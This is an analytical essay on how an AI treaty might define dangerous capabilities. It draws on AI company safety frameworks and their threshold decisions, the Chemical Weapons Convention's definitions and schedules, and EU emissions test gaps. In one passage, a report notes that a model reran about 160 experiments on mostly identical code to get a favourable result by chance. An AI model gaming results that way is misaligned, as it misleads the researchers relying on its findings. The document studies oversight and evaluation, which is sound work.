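AI companies have had to decide whether their own models were "able" to do something, though no treaty body has ruled on an AI model under a similar clause, such as Article B. Since 2023 the leading companies have published safety frameworks, which describe dangerous abilities and the safeguards the company will adopt once a model has them. Their staff have had to judge whether models had these abilities, often on evidence as incomplete as the evidence about M.

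### Three companies' thresholds

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has a threshold for AI able to "fully automate, or otherwise dramatically accelerate" the work of large teams of leading researchers in fields such as energy, weapons and AI. For now, Anthropic looks only at AI research. It would consider the threshold met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a cost within a factor of five, or if AI progress accelerated dramatically and automation was a likely cause.

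Anthropic's policy doesn't name the tests that will be used to decide whether a model has reached a threshold. The company's experts assess the evidence, and other staff criticise their draft. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the policy, then decide.

OpenAI's April 2025 *Preparedness Framework* tracks models' abilities in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, with a High and a Critical level for each. According to *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical commentary, a model is High in biology if it gives "meaningful counterfactual assistance" to novices who want to create known biological or chemical threats. "Counterfactual" means compared with what the novices could do with the tools of 2021. An internal Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation based on test results and expert opinion, and OpenAI's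 leadership decides.

The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework includes a capability level for models that could fully automate the work of any Google team working to improve AI, at roughly comparable cost. Testers set a lower alert threshold so that a model should trigger a warning before it reaches that level, and the company's internal governance bodies review the case.

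Under all three frameworks, developers consider test results but don't decide on them alone. The first version of Anthropic's policy, from 2023, was closer to Article A because it relied on evaluations specified in advance. Anthropic dropped that requirement in October 2024 because fixed tests might miss new risks or be stricter than the danger justified. Its most accurate tests also changed too often for the board to approve them beforehand.

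The first version also contained numbers like those in the completed Article B. It required testers to use 1% of a model's computation for elicitation and to keep a sixfold safety margin below each threshold. Anthropic replaced these numbers with general requirements after finding that specific methods went out of date and that nobody could yet say how large the margin should be. Anthropic (2026) records that in one field its tests hadn't been designed to establish the sixfold margin.

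### Claude Opus 4 and ChatGPT agent

In May 2025 Anthropic had to decide which safeguards to use for Claude Opus 4. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* of that month set a threshold at the ability to help people with basic technical training obtain and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A model could keep the ordinary safeguards only if its abilities were "sufficiently far away" from this threshold. To keep them for Opus 4, Anthropic therefore needed evidence that the model was well short of the threshold, rather than just a lack of evidence that it had reached it. Anthropic's tests no longer showed this as clearly as they had for every earlier model.

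Anthropic released Opus 4 on 22 May with stronger safeguards, called ASL-3, without concluding that the model had crossed the threshold. The safeguards included filters to block dangerous questions about weapons and tighter security against theft of the model's weights. The policy also required a follow-up assessment to check that the model didn't need even stronger safeguards.

In April 2026 Anthropic still found it "hard to be confident" whether its much stronger Claude Mythos Preview had the corresponding ability for chemical and biological weapons. In September 2026, sixteen months after the precaution, it judged that Claude Mythos 5.1 did have it. If Anthropic had waited for a positive finding before strengthening its safeguards, it would have released more than a year's worth of models under the weaker ones, and some of those models may have had the ability.

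OpenAI made a similar decision in July 2025 about ChatGPT agent, a product that could browse the web and use a computer on a customer's behalf. The High threshold was the ability to meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the product could do this, but classified it as High and launched it with the safeguards for that level.

OpenAI had rated GPT-5.6 Sol and earlier models no higher than High in cybersecurity. After tests and expert assessments of newer capabilities in 2026, it concluded that it "cannot rule out" the Critical level, and announced this the next day.

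Such findings are useful because dangerous abilities are hard to rule out and safeguards take time to build. But after both 2025 decisions, the companies still put their products on sale, whereas a finding under Article B would have forbidden both. To launch, the companies accepted extra costs and blocked some legitimate users' questions.

### Claude Mythos Preview after the tests saturated

By 2026 the harder question for Anthropic was whether its models could automate AI research. Its tests could once show that a model lacked abilities needed for this work, but most were saturated when Anthropic assessed Claude Opus 4.6 that February. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* found that the company's conclusion about the model rested mainly on a survey of 16 Anthropic staff.

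Anthropic faced the same problem with Mythos Preview two months later. On every research task, the model beat the thresholds that Anthropic had set at four and eight hours of expert work. It also beat the 40-hour thresholds on about two thirds of the tasks. In one task, it made a piece of code run 399 times faster, against a 40-hour threshold of 300 times. Anthropic acknowledged that the tests no longer provided evidence that the model was below the limit.

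Anthropic then surveyed 18 employees. One thought Mythos Preview could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer, and four thought it had an even chance of doing so after three months' work on the software around it. With the previous model, such numbers had fallen after Anthropic discussed the question with respondents. Anthropic suspected the same would happen with Mythos Preview, but it didn't hold those discussions this time. An accuser in a treaty dispute would object that employees might lower their estimates after talking with their employer even if their first estimates were right.

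Anthropic also collected failures from daily work. In one session, a user found four factual errors in a tutorial the model had written, some after asking it to check its facts. In another, the model ran about 160 further experiments, mostly on identical code, to try to get a favorable result by chance. These cases help explain why staff didn't trust Mythos Preview to work alone. They are weaker evidence about Anthropic's other route to the threshold, since a model that makes foolish mistakes could still greatly speed up research if people caught them.

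The results of an outside test were more favourable. Mythos Preview rediscovered four of the five main insights from an unpublished machine learning project, while Opus 4.6 had found two. The testers estimated that an experienced engineer would need several days to a week to find and implement those four. They warned that the task suited AI unusually well, because the model could check its progress quickly.

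Anthropic's adapted capability index showed that its models had recently been improving between 1.86 and 4.3 times as fast as before, depending on where analysts divided the earlier period from the later one. On its face, most of that range is above the doubling that the policy gives as an example of dramatic acceleration. Anthropic gave several reasons for not treating this as crossing the threshold. It had interviewed the people behind the main advances and concluded that AI had given them little help. It called this its most direct evidence, but also the evidence it could least support in public, because the details were sensitive. The trend also reflected help from earlier models, and couldn't show what Mythos Preview would contribute to its successors.

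Anthropic staff estimated that Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive as they would be without AI. Anthropic argued that research doesn't speed up by the same factor, because progress also depends on computation. It estimated that doubling the pace of progress through productivity alone would take a roughly 40-fold productivity gain.

That argument holds only if progress responds weakly to productivity. If progress rises as a fixed power of productivity, Anthropic's estimate implies a power of about 0.19 (ln 2 / ln 40), so a fourfold gain speeds up progress by about 30% (4^0.19 ≈ 1.3). With a power of 0.5, the same gain would double the pace (4^0.5 = 2), and Mythos Preview would probably be over the threshold. Anthropic gave its conclusion but not the power, so outsiders couldn't check the most important step in the argument.

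It was also unclear what "four times as productive" meant. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* considers one reading, in which Anthropic would be just as happy if its technical staff gave up AI but got four hours of work done in every hour. If that were true, it argues, advanced AI would probably arrive much sooner.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer judged that Mythos Preview did not seem close to replacing the company's researchers, especially senior ones. The officer drew on conversations with employees and observation of their work. Anthropic held the conclusion "with less confidence than for any prior model" and admitted that it was hard to show outsiders the basis for it. Article B allows this kind of evidence, but another government would have little reason to trust it.

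### An estimate of 1.97 and a threshold of 2

Anthropic reached the same conclusion about the models that followed. In June it placed Claude Mythos 5 well below its engineers and on the expected trend, and METR's tests were consistent with this. In August the company published a risk report on its models as they stood in mid-July. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public version with the private one that METR read. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI had made research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was just below two. It thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also found a factor above two plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators.

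METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the risk of catastrophe from these models was low. But METR also thought it "plausible" that the models had crossed the threshold, which Anthropic intends as an early warning.

METR's October estimate that Anthropic's pace had doubled is uncertain (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). It ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace depending on how analysts treat the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 times if they include other companies' models. METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI.

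When Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2 in November, it again decided that the model was under the threshold. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, thinks such decisions are "a function of vibes" that usually turn out well, but he disagreed with this one because METR had published its estimate only days before. METR (2026) had judged from a September evaluation that Mythos 5.2 probably couldn't fully automate AI research. The two positions are compatible because either doubling a company's pace of research or replacing its researchers would cross the threshold, and the first can happen without the second.

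Anthropic's threshold describes an ability, but by this point the argument was about a number just below a limit, with a margin of error that extended well past the limit. M's 46% under Article A raises the same problem. A definition based on abilities also has this problem once it includes a figure, and here the parties hadn't even agreed on how to calculate the figure.

The outcome therefore depended on how Anthropic handled uncertainty. In 2025, it applied the stronger safeguards to a model that might have been near the weapons threshold. Under the 2026 policy, the research threshold is met only if Anthropic determines that it is. If the company had needed to show that its July models were "sufficiently far away" from a doubling, it would have struggled, because its central estimate was just below two.

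### Changes to the wording

Anthropic has also changed what the research threshold says. The table shows how it has described a dramatic acceleration of AI research.

| Date | Anthropic's description |
|---|---|
| March 2025 | A dramatic acceleration in the rate of effective scaling |
| February 2026 | Two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018–2024, in a single year |
| April 2026 | AI progress at, for example, double the pace, for reasons related to automation |
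| July 2026 | Progress at twice both the expected rate and the fastest sustained rate without much help from AI, with automation plausibly responsible for much of the doubling |

Anthropic made the April change because readers could have taken the February wording to mean doubling researchers' productivity, which is much easier than doubling progress. The July change excludes a case in which AI does a great deal of research but only makes up for a slowdown elsewhere. Anthropic says it wants to detect the start of runaway self-improvement, which such a case might not lead to. This exclusion makes the threshold harder to cross. But the July wording also seems to require less evidence that automation caused the doubling, since automation need only be a plausible explanation for much of it.

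The March 2025 policy also had a lower level, for models that could fully automate entry-level AI research. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic found that Opus 4.6 hadn't reached this level, but admitted that ruling it out was becoming difficult and required more subjective judgements than it would like. It published the kind of risk report that crossing the level would have required. Two weeks later, Anthropic completely rewrote the policy and removed the level. A critic could call the removal convenient. Anthropic says a new threshold, for AI that might sabotage important work, is similar in spirit to the old level, and that several past models would exceed it.

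The clearest case is Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons. In April 2026 it covered models that could "significantly help" groups such as expert-backed teams to make weapons capable of far more harm than past catastrophes. Anthropic acknowledged that on "a very literal reading", Mythos Preview and many other models had already crossed it, because they made such teams more productive in general. It said this reading didn't match the danger it had in mind, and in May it revised the threshold, which now covers models that can substitute for rare experts whose skills are the main obstacle to making such weapons.

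The revision is sensible, because a limit that any good research assistant would cross is of little use. Anthropic also disclosed the problem before fixing it. But it had already cleared Mythos Preview by reading the text the way it planned to revise it, and nobody outside the company had the power to object.

Critics have made similar complaints about OpenAI. Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025) reports that the April 2025 rewrite dropped the low and medium levels of risk. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, objects that the rewrite also downgraded or excluded important areas of risk, and that its list of changes is incomplete. Another criticism, made in the commentary that quotes the High biology threshold, is that the threshold doesn't specify whether a model has to help 0.01% of novices or all of them. OpenAI anticipated such concerns by publishing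 the criteria it had used to choose which abilities to track. Among other things, the risk has to be plausible, severe, new and measurable. Requiring risks to be measurable keeps the framework practical, but it could exclude a danger simply because nobody has found a way to test for it.

The consequences of crossing a threshold have changed as well. In its original policy, Anthropic promised to pause if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before the next level, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. Since February 2026 the company has separated what it will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry. It argues that if one careful developer stops while others continue, the least careful will set the pace. A treaty that bound every developer would remove much of that problem, so this change is a poor guide to how states would behave under such a treaty.

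### When states judge one another

A company that wrongly classifies its own model as dangerous bears the consequences itself, but a state that wrongly classifies a rival's model harms the rival and may benefit its own companies. "Cannot rule out" would be a dangerous standard for Article B because M's accuser could nearly always meet it. Some doubt would remain however many tests M failed. Governments might accept the standard if meeting it led only to extra monitoring or tighter security, which is closer to what Anthropic and OpenAI imposed on themselves.

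Outside reviewers would also need stronger rights than they have today. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could help other developers move faster. It could also review and edit METR's summary of the Mythos 5.2 tests before METR approved the final text. METR could still publish its main conclusions, including the unwelcome one about the July models. But an expert body would include people from rival countries, which would give M's developer an even stronger reason to withhold its evidence. The accuser would also not accept a report that M's home state had edited.

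Amending a treaty is also much harder than amending a company policy. Anthropic issued five versions of its policy between February and July 2026, and its board could approve each one. If Article B had contained the "significantly help" wording, the expert body would have had to apply it until all the states agreed on a replacement. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a treaty's words carry their ordinary meaning, read in context and in light of the treaty's purpose. M's accuser would rely on the ordinary meaning and M's home state on the purpose. The need for agreement would stop either of them from quietly changing the definition to suit a new model, but it would also delay the correction of a bad definition.

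## The Chemical Weapons Convention: a general criterion and lists of chemicals

A treaty can keep a broad definition for decades if its members can deal with new cases without having to amend the treaty. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, defines chemical weapons broadly and also lists particular chemicals. Members can change the lists through a quicker procedure than a treaty amendment. The convention has 193 member states, and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague employs its inspectors.

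### The definition in Article II

Each member promises never to develop, produce, stockpile, transfer or use chemical weapons. The definition of a chemical weapon in Article II starts from what a substance can do. A chemical is toxic if its chemical action "can cause death, temporary incapacitation or permanent harm" to people or animals. Its origin doesn't matter, so ricin from castor beans and a nerve agent from a laboratory both count. An explosive that kills by its blast doesn't count, because the harm isn't chemical.

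Article II sets no minimum dose. Bleach, petrol and most medicines can kill someone who takes enough of them, so the word "can" covers a wide range of ordinary products. The drafters could accept this breadth because the rest of the definition narrows it.

A toxic chemical is a chemical weapon "except where intended for purposes not prohibited under this Convention". This exception, called the general purpose criterion, covers four groups of purposes: peaceful work such as industry, farming, research and medicine; protection against chemical attack; military uses that don't depend on poisoning as a method of warfare; and law enforcement, including riot control. The Trench's *What is a chemical weapon?*, a post on a disarmament blog, points out that prohibition is the default. The treaty therefore doesn't need to list the ways of misusing a chemical, and it covers chemicals invented after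 the negotiations ended.

Intentions are hard to inspect, so Article II adds that the exception applies only "as long as the types and quantities are consistent with such purposes". A hospital might keep a few grams of a dangerous drug to treat patients, but it couldn't justify ten tonnes on medical grounds, because no hospital needs that much. Inspectors can weigh a stockpile and check whether the amount fits the owner's stated purpose.

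The definition also covers munitions and equipment specifically designed to release toxic chemicals. Each component counts separately, so a state can't avoid the ban by storing its shells and chemicals in different places.

### Lists to direct inspections

Inspectors can't visit every place that holds toxic chemicals. The Convention therefore has three lists, called schedules, and the OPCW's *Annex on Chemicals* gives the criteria for each.

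Schedule 1 is for chemicals that states have developed or used as weapons, or that could easily serve as weapons, and that have little or no peaceful use. Sarin and mustard gas are on it. Schedule 2 is for chemicals that pose a significant risk but that industry doesn't make in large commercial quantities. One of them goes into inks and dyes and can also be turned into mustard gas. Schedule 3 is for chemicals that industry may produce on a large scale. According to the OPCW's *Scheduled chemicals and riot control agents* (2024), it includes an ingredient of personal care products that is also a precursor of nitrogen mustard, a blister agent. (A precursor is a chemical from which someone can make another.)

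These criteria leave room for judgement, since members only have to take them into account. Once a chemical is on a list, however, the duties that follow depend mostly on quantities. Each member may produce no more than one tonne of Schedule 1 chemicals a year, according to the OPCW's *Controlled Chemicals*, and inspectors may visit every declared Schedule 1 facility. The other thresholds below come from the UK government's *Chemical Weapons Convention* (2025), Singapore Customs and India's National Authority for the CWC. The amounts are annual, and those for Schedule 2 include chemicals that a site processes or consumes, while the rest cover only production.

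| Chemicals | A site must declare above | Routine inspection is possible above |
|---|---|---|
| BZ, a drug that incapacitates people (Schedule 2) | 1 kg | 10 kg |
| Other toxic chemicals in Schedule 2 | 100 kg | 1 tonne |
| Precursors in Schedule 2 | 1 tonne | 10 tonnes |
| Schedule 3 | 30 tonnes | 200 tonnes |
| Unlisted organic chemicals | 200 tonnes | 200 tonnes |

The last row covers most compounds of carbon. Stricter reporting applies to those that contain phosphorus, sulfur or fluorine, elements found in many nerve agents.

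These thresholds work much like Article A's limit of 50%. If a factory makes 250 tonnes of a Schedule 3 chemical, nobody needs to discuss what the chemical is for before sending inspectors. But the factory is still legal and only becomes subject to inspection, whereas a model that crosses Article A's limit is forbidden. A site that stays below every threshold can still be illegal. Someone who makes a gram of sarin, or of an unlisted poison, to murder a neighbour has made a chemical weapon.

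The Annex on Chemicals states that the schedules identify chemicals for verification and "do not constitute a definition of chemical weapons". The general criterion defines what the treaty prohibits.

Many entries name a family of chemicals instead of a single one. In the entry that includes sarin, one part of the molecule may have up to ten carbon atoms, and another may be any of four small groups. The OPCW's guide explains that families let inspectors control related substances without listing each one. Families also make it harder to evade the list by altering a molecule slightly, although a large enough change will still produce an unlisted chemical.

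### Chlorine in Syria

Chlorine shows why the lists couldn't serve as the definition. The Convention doesn't list it, and industry produces more than 55 million tonnes of it a year. Syria joined the Convention in 2013 and declared 1,300 tons of chemical weapons, which have since been destroyed. CTV News reported that Syria didn't have to declare chlorine, because chlorine has ordinary industrial uses.

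An OPCW fact-finding mission then investigated attacks on three villages in northern Syria between April and August 2014, in which 13 people died. The organisation's Executive Council discussed the findings on 4 February 2015 and, in its decision, expressed "serious concern" about the mission's conclusion, held with "a high degree of confidence", that chlorine had been used as a weapon there (OPCW, 2015). Chlorine is not on the schedules, so these attacks would not have counted as chemical weapons use if the schedules had been the definition.

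The UN Security Council agreed about the law a month later. The United Nations' *Adopting Resolution 2209 (2015), Security Council Condemns Use of Chlorine Gas* (2015) records 14 votes in favour and one abstention, by Venezuela. Under the resolution, any use of chlorine as a weapon by Syria would violate the Convention. Russia voted in favour even though, according to The Trench, it tends to emphasise the schedules over the general criterion.

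The states disagreed about who had carried out the attacks. The fact-finding mission had no mandate to assign responsibility, and the American ambassador complained that some members treated this as proof of innocence. Russia's ambassador replied that the mission's report had critical gaps and that only the OPCW's governing bodies could find a violation.

In 2018 the OPCW's members decided to set up a team to identify the attackers. The team's fifth report, published by the OPCW (2026) in January, covers an attack on 1 October 2016 near Kafr Zeita, the scene of one of the 2014 attacks. The investigators reviewed over 15,600 files, 53 witness statements and data on 13 samples. They examined the chloride in the rust inside a gas cylinder, a chemical marker in its paint and the loss of zinc from its brass valve, and considered whether someone could have staged the scene. They concluded that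 there were "reasonable grounds to believe" that a Syrian air force helicopter had dropped the cylinder and that the chlorine had injured 35 people they could name.

The report came more than nine years after the attack. The Syrian authorities did not cooperate with the team until after the president fled in December 2024, and the team could not compel anyone to give it evidence. It also has no authority to decide that a state has broken the Convention, which is up to the member states. In July 2026 the member states restored Syria's voting rights in the OPCW, according to Euronews' *OPCW reinstates Syria’s voting rights, citing 'significant change in circumstances'* (2026).

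The broad definition settled the legal question within months, but it couldn't speed up evidence collection. A treaty on AI would need much faster access to evidence. If an expert body took nine years to reach a finding about Model M, far stronger models would long since have replaced it.

### Little routine inspection of unlisted chemicals

The chlorine attacks support the common criticism that the Convention prohibits far more than anyone checks. The ban covers every toxic chemical, but a state can keep thousands of tonnes of chlorine without telling the OPCW. Even the rule on unlisted organic chemicals doesn't apply, because chlorine contains no carbon. The Trench argues that the quantities involved make any inspection scheme for chlorine impossible. It adds that none of the negotiators in the late 1980s and early 1990s expected anyone to choose chlorine as a weapon again.

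Defenders can reply that inspectors visit many plants that make nothing on the lists. The UK government (2016) explains that these plants are relevant because of their "versatile production capabilities". A factory that can make many kinds of organic chemical might be able to switch to making a weapon. The OPCW planned to raise its industrial inspections from 209 in 2011 to 241 in 2014, with all the additional visits going to these plants. The annual plan has since fallen to 200 inspections, but most still go to these plants.

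This works well for large factories, but it does nothing about chlorine or a laboratory that makes a few grams of an unlisted nerve agent. In those cases, members can request a challenge inspection or the OPCW can investigate an alleged attack, but both depend on other members noticing something suspicious first. Article B would have the same weakness without routine testing. M's accuser had logs of M's long project, and without them, perhaps nobody would have asked whether M was over the limit.

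### Novichok and the first change to the schedules

The Soviet Union developed the Novichok nerve agents during the Cold War, and the Convention's original schedules did not list them. On 4 March 2018, somebody tried to kill the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal with one in Salisbury, England. A second exposure in nearby Amesbury on 30 June led to a death. The OPCW's *Technical Change to Schedule 1(A) of the Annex on Chemicals* (2019) describes the substance as "a toxic chemical that is unscheduled".

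The agent used in Salisbury was already a chemical weapon before it was listed, since it was highly toxic and nobody could claim a permitted purpose for using it there. Listing it mainly improved monitoring. Alastair Hay, a toxicologist quoted by The Wire, said that the OPCW "can now keep tabs on these chemicals". Members have to declare facilities that make the chemicals and count the chemicals towards the limit of one tonne a year. According to the OPCW (2020), they also have to declare certain new facilities at least 180 days before work begins.

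An ordinary amendment to the Convention is very hard to pass. Under Article XV, a special conference must adopt it by a majority of all member states with none voting against, and every state that voted for it must then ratify it. Changes to the lists follow a simpler procedure. According to OPCW documents, the United States, Canada and the Netherlands proposed the first such change on 16 October 2018.

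| Step | Time allowed | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| The Director-General evaluates the proposal | 60 days | Evaluation on 14 December 2018, after 59 days |
| The Executive Council makes a recommendation | 90 days | Recommended on 14 January 2019, after 90 days |
| Any member may object | 90 days | Russia objected on 9 April 2019 |
| After an objection, all the members decide | Their next annual session | Adopted on 27 November 2019 |
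| The change takes effect | 180 days after notification | In force on 7 June 2020 |

Russia had meanwhile made its own proposal in November 2018. CBW Events, which tracks developments in chemical and biological weapons, reports that the Western proposal covered two families of chemicals and the Russian one five, and that both included the Salisbury agent. Many delegations doubted that the fifth Russian family met the criteria for Schedule 1, and the Council did not adopt the proposal. Burundi objected to that outcome on the same day that Russia objected to the outcome of the Western proposal. After talks with the three Western governments, Russia submitted a modified proposal in September 2019, which the members accepted, as recorded in the OPCW's *Changes to Schedule 1 of the Annex on Chemicals* (2019).

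Members adopted both proposals by consensus, and the OPCW's *Statement by the Director-General in Response to the Adoption of Two Decisions* (2019) confirms that no state had to ratify them. The changes took effect exactly 600 days after the first proposal, based on the date in the OPCW's *Consolidated Text of Adopted Changes to Schedule 1* (2019). The process would have taken about a year if nobody had objected. These were the first additions to the lists since 1997, according to Chemistry World.

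Russia's objection therefore caused a delay of about eight months. Under the ordinary amendment procedure, a Russian vote against the change would have blocked it. The delay did limited harm, because Novichok agents were illegal throughout the 600 days and only the monitoring was delayed.

Under Article A the suite defines the prohibition, so a delay of this length would matter much more. If M's successors became dangerous in a way that Suite S didn't measure, they would remain legal until the states agreed on new tasks. At its recent pace, the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index would rise by about 23 points in 600 days, roughly the difference between the scores of GPT-5 and Claude Fable 5.2.

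### Chemicals that act on the central nervous system

In October 2002, armed attackers held hundreds of people hostage in a Moscow theatre. Russian special forces ended the siege by filling the building with an aerosol of chemicals that act on the central nervous system. The Arms Control Association's *Arias Appointed for Second Term at OPCW* records that 125 people died from the chemicals.

Such chemicals are clearly toxic in the Convention's sense, since they cause at least "temporary incapacitation". The difficulty was the exception for law enforcement. The Convention lets police use riot control agents such as tear gas, which it defines as unlisted chemicals whose irritating or disabling effects soon disappear. Scientists can apply that definition to particular substances fairly easily. In 2017, the OPCW's Scientific Advisory Board assessed 60 candidates and found that 17 met the definition.

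The board concluded that chemicals acting on the central nervous system are not riot control agents, because they work mainly on the brain and their effects usually go beyond temporary irritation. But the exception covers "law enforcement including domestic riot control purposes". The word "including" suggests that police may use some toxic chemicals other than riot control agents, and the text doesn't specify which.

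On 1 December 2021 the member states adopted the OPCW's *Understanding Regarding the Aerosolised Use of Central Nervous System-Acting Chemicals* (2021), which declares the aerosol use of these chemicals "inconsistent with law enforcement purposes". This reasoning relies partly on the condition about types and quantities. A drug such as fentanyl can be safe when a doctor controls the dose, but the OPCW (2021) explains that its safety margin may be very low as an aerosol. The mist spreads unevenly, people react to it differently, and the police need it to work quickly. A concentration high enough to knock out every armed attacker in a building is therefore likely to kill some hostages.

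The decision passed by 85 votes to 10, with 33 abstentions. Russia and China voted against it. Russia's envoy, Alexander Shulgin, objected that it didn't specify which chemicals it was meant to ban. According to TASS, he said there were about 10,000 such substances, used in farming, medicine and other fields. TASS also reported that he thought the decision was meant to allow "arbitrary interpretations" of the Convention.

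Shulgin's complaint resembles one that developers could make about Article B, that they can't tell from the text what is forbidden. The complaint seems weaker here, because the decision covers only the use of aerosols in law enforcement and doesn't affect other permitted purposes, such as farming and anaesthesia.

The vote is a better reason for doubt, because more than a third of the states that took part opposed the decision or abstained. A government that voted against it could argue that an "understanding" doesn't change what it agreed to when it joined. Switzerland was one of the countries behind the proposal, and its government's *Understanding regarding the aerosolized use of central nervous system-acting chemicals* (2021) mentions years of work on the subject. The decision came 19 years after the Moscow siege. Members had reached consensus on the Novichok agents, which are particular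 molecules, but couldn't reach it on what "law enforcement" allows.

### How far the comparison with AI goes

An AI treaty could likewise define its prohibition by an ability and use a test to direct inspections. But the Convention supports Article B less than it first appears to.

The most important difference is that the Convention's ban depends on what a chemical is for. Chlorine is legal for treating water but illegal in a bomb, though it is equally toxic in both. Article B depends only on ability, so M's developer couldn't defend M by showing that it wanted M for medical research.

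The drafters could add an exception for permitted purposes, but it would be hard to enforce. To turn industrial chlorine into a weapon, a government has to move it, put it into cylinders or shells and deliver it, and each step may leave evidence. But M's developer could switch M from designing drugs to designing its successor by typing a new instruction. The condition on quantities would also be hard to adapt, since anyone with one copy of M can make more. The nearest equivalent to quantity is probably computing power. If a company claimed that M only answered customers' questions but ran thousands of copies on long research projects, inspectors would have good reason to doubt the claim.

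Because the Convention emphasizes purpose, its members rarely have to argue about ability. So many substances "can" cause harm that almost nobody disputes this part of the definition, and the cases described here were about facts or permitted purposes. The dispute over M is entirely about whether it "can" do research, and the Convention's long record doesn't show that an expert body could settle that kind of question.

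Members have had trouble with one part of the Convention that does rely on ability. Chemical weapons made between 1925 and 1946 count as old chemical weapons, and fall under different destruction rules, if they have deteriorated so much that "they can no longer be used". According to the OPCW's *What is a Chemical Weapon?*, members have yet to decide how to judge this, and classifying these weapons "remains problematic".

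Article II is much more successful at defining another ability, a factory's production capacity, as the amount of a chemical the factory could make in a year, regardless of how much it actually makes. The usual measure is output "under conditions optimized for maximum quantity", as shown by test runs. The inspectorate would similarly want to see M's best performance. But without test runs, engineers can still calculate a factory's output from its design, while nobody can calculate a model's research ability that way.

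Chemicals also have stable properties that laboratories can measure consistently. A sarin molecule has the same structure everywhere, and it doesn't react differently because someone is testing it. The OPCW sends samples to designated laboratories, which must take part in regular proficiency tests to keep that status, according to WFUNA's *WIMUNNY26 OPCW Study Guide* (2025). If two of them disagree about a sample, one has probably made a mistake, whereas two laboratories that get different scores from M may both be right.

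A chemical's structure also predicts its effects fairly well, so the schedules can list whole families of chemicals. One criterion for Schedule 1 is that a chemical has a structure closely related to that of a listed chemical and has comparable properties. No feature of an AI model predicts its abilities as reliably. GPT-4o and o3 had almost the same pretraining loss, but o3 was far more capable, so a treaty that listed models by their loss would have treated the two as similar.

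## Vehicle emissions: a legal limit tied to a test cycle

A car's emissions vary with its surroundings and use, unlike the structure of a sarin molecule. They can rise in cold weather or at high speed, and the engine's software adjusts them from moment to moment. To set a numerical limit, regulators had to fix the conditions of measurement, as the drafters of Article A did for M's score. The European Union (EU) relied on a laboratory test for decades. Manufacturers steadily reduced emissions in the test, but emissions on the road fell much less.

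### Type approval and the old European test

A manufacturer needs type approval before it can sell a new car model in the EU. It applies to one member country's authority, which supervises tests on a sample of the model and issues a certificate that every other member accepts. The manufacturer must then build its cars to match the approved design.

From the 1990s until the late 2010s, the emissions test followed the New European Driving Cycle. The car stood on rollers in a laboratory at 20–30°C, with its air conditioning off, while a driver kept to a prescribed speed for each second of an 11 km trip. The trip took just under 20 minutes and mostly imitated gentle city traffic. The car averaged 34 km/h and briefly reached 120 km/h near the end.

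The EU limited the average carbon dioxide (CO2) emissions of each manufacturer's new cars. Each diesel model also had to meet a limit on nitrogen oxides (NOx), which harm health and help form smog. The limit was 180 mg per kilometre under the Euro 5 standard and 80 mg under its successor, Euro 6.

These limits applied only to the test. *Pan-NOx Diesel Emissions Group Litigation* (2026), the High Court's official summary of its judgment in a large English lawsuit over diesel cars, reports that both sides agreed the cars did not have to meet the limits in other driving. In this respect the limits worked like the completed Article A, under which a model that scores 46% in the official test is legal whatever it does elsewhere. The EU also banned devices that weaken a car's emission controls outside the test, but courts still disagree about what that ban covers.

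### A widening gap

The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a nonprofit research group, has compared official CO2 figures with drivers' actual fuel use since 2012. Nearly all the carbon in fuel becomes CO2, so anyone who knows how much fuel a car burned can calculate its emissions. *From Laboratory to Road* (Tietge, Díaz and colleagues, 2019) covers about 1.3 million cars in eight European countries, using data from drivers, company fleets and motoring magazines. Cars built in 2001 emitted about 8% more CO2 than their official figures, and those built in 2017 emitted 39% more.

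The exact size of the gap depends on the sample, but every source showed it growing. The ICCT's *From Laboratory to Road* (2016) put it at 42% in 2015, while a later recalculation from German drivers' records alone gives a peak of 37% in 2016. Official emissions fell by 30% between 2001 and 2017, but the 2019 study estimates that real emissions fell by only 10%.

The gap grew faster after the EU made its CO2 targets mandatory in 2009, and it tended to jump when a manufacturer redesigned a model. That pattern makes sense if manufacturers were preparing each new model for the test. Changes in driving habits wouldn't produce it.

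The gap was far larger for diesel NOx. In 2014 the ICCT reported that 15 new diesel cars, measured on the road, emitted an average of about seven times the Euro 6 limit.

Some of the CO2 gap came from the test itself. Systems that switch the engine off when a car stops save more fuel in the test than on most real trips, because the car spends more of the test standing still. In *From Laboratory to Road*, Tietge, Zacharof and colleagues (2015) attributed about a tenth of the 2014 gap to such technologies, and another tenth to equipment such as air conditioning that was off or not fully counted during the test. A manufacturer could benefit from both without any special preparation.

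Much more of the gap came from tolerances in the rules. Before the laboratory test, engineers drive the car on a track, put it in neutral and time how quickly it slows down. They use the result to set the resistance of the laboratory rollers. Manufacturers could choose favourable tyres, tracks and weather, so the rollers applied too little resistance. The 2015 study estimated that this explained about a quarter of the gap. More than half came from the laboratory stage, where manufacturers could use special driving techniques, start with a well-charged battery or fit parts that differed from those in the cars they sold. The ICCT called these practices loopholes, and many of them were probably lawful.

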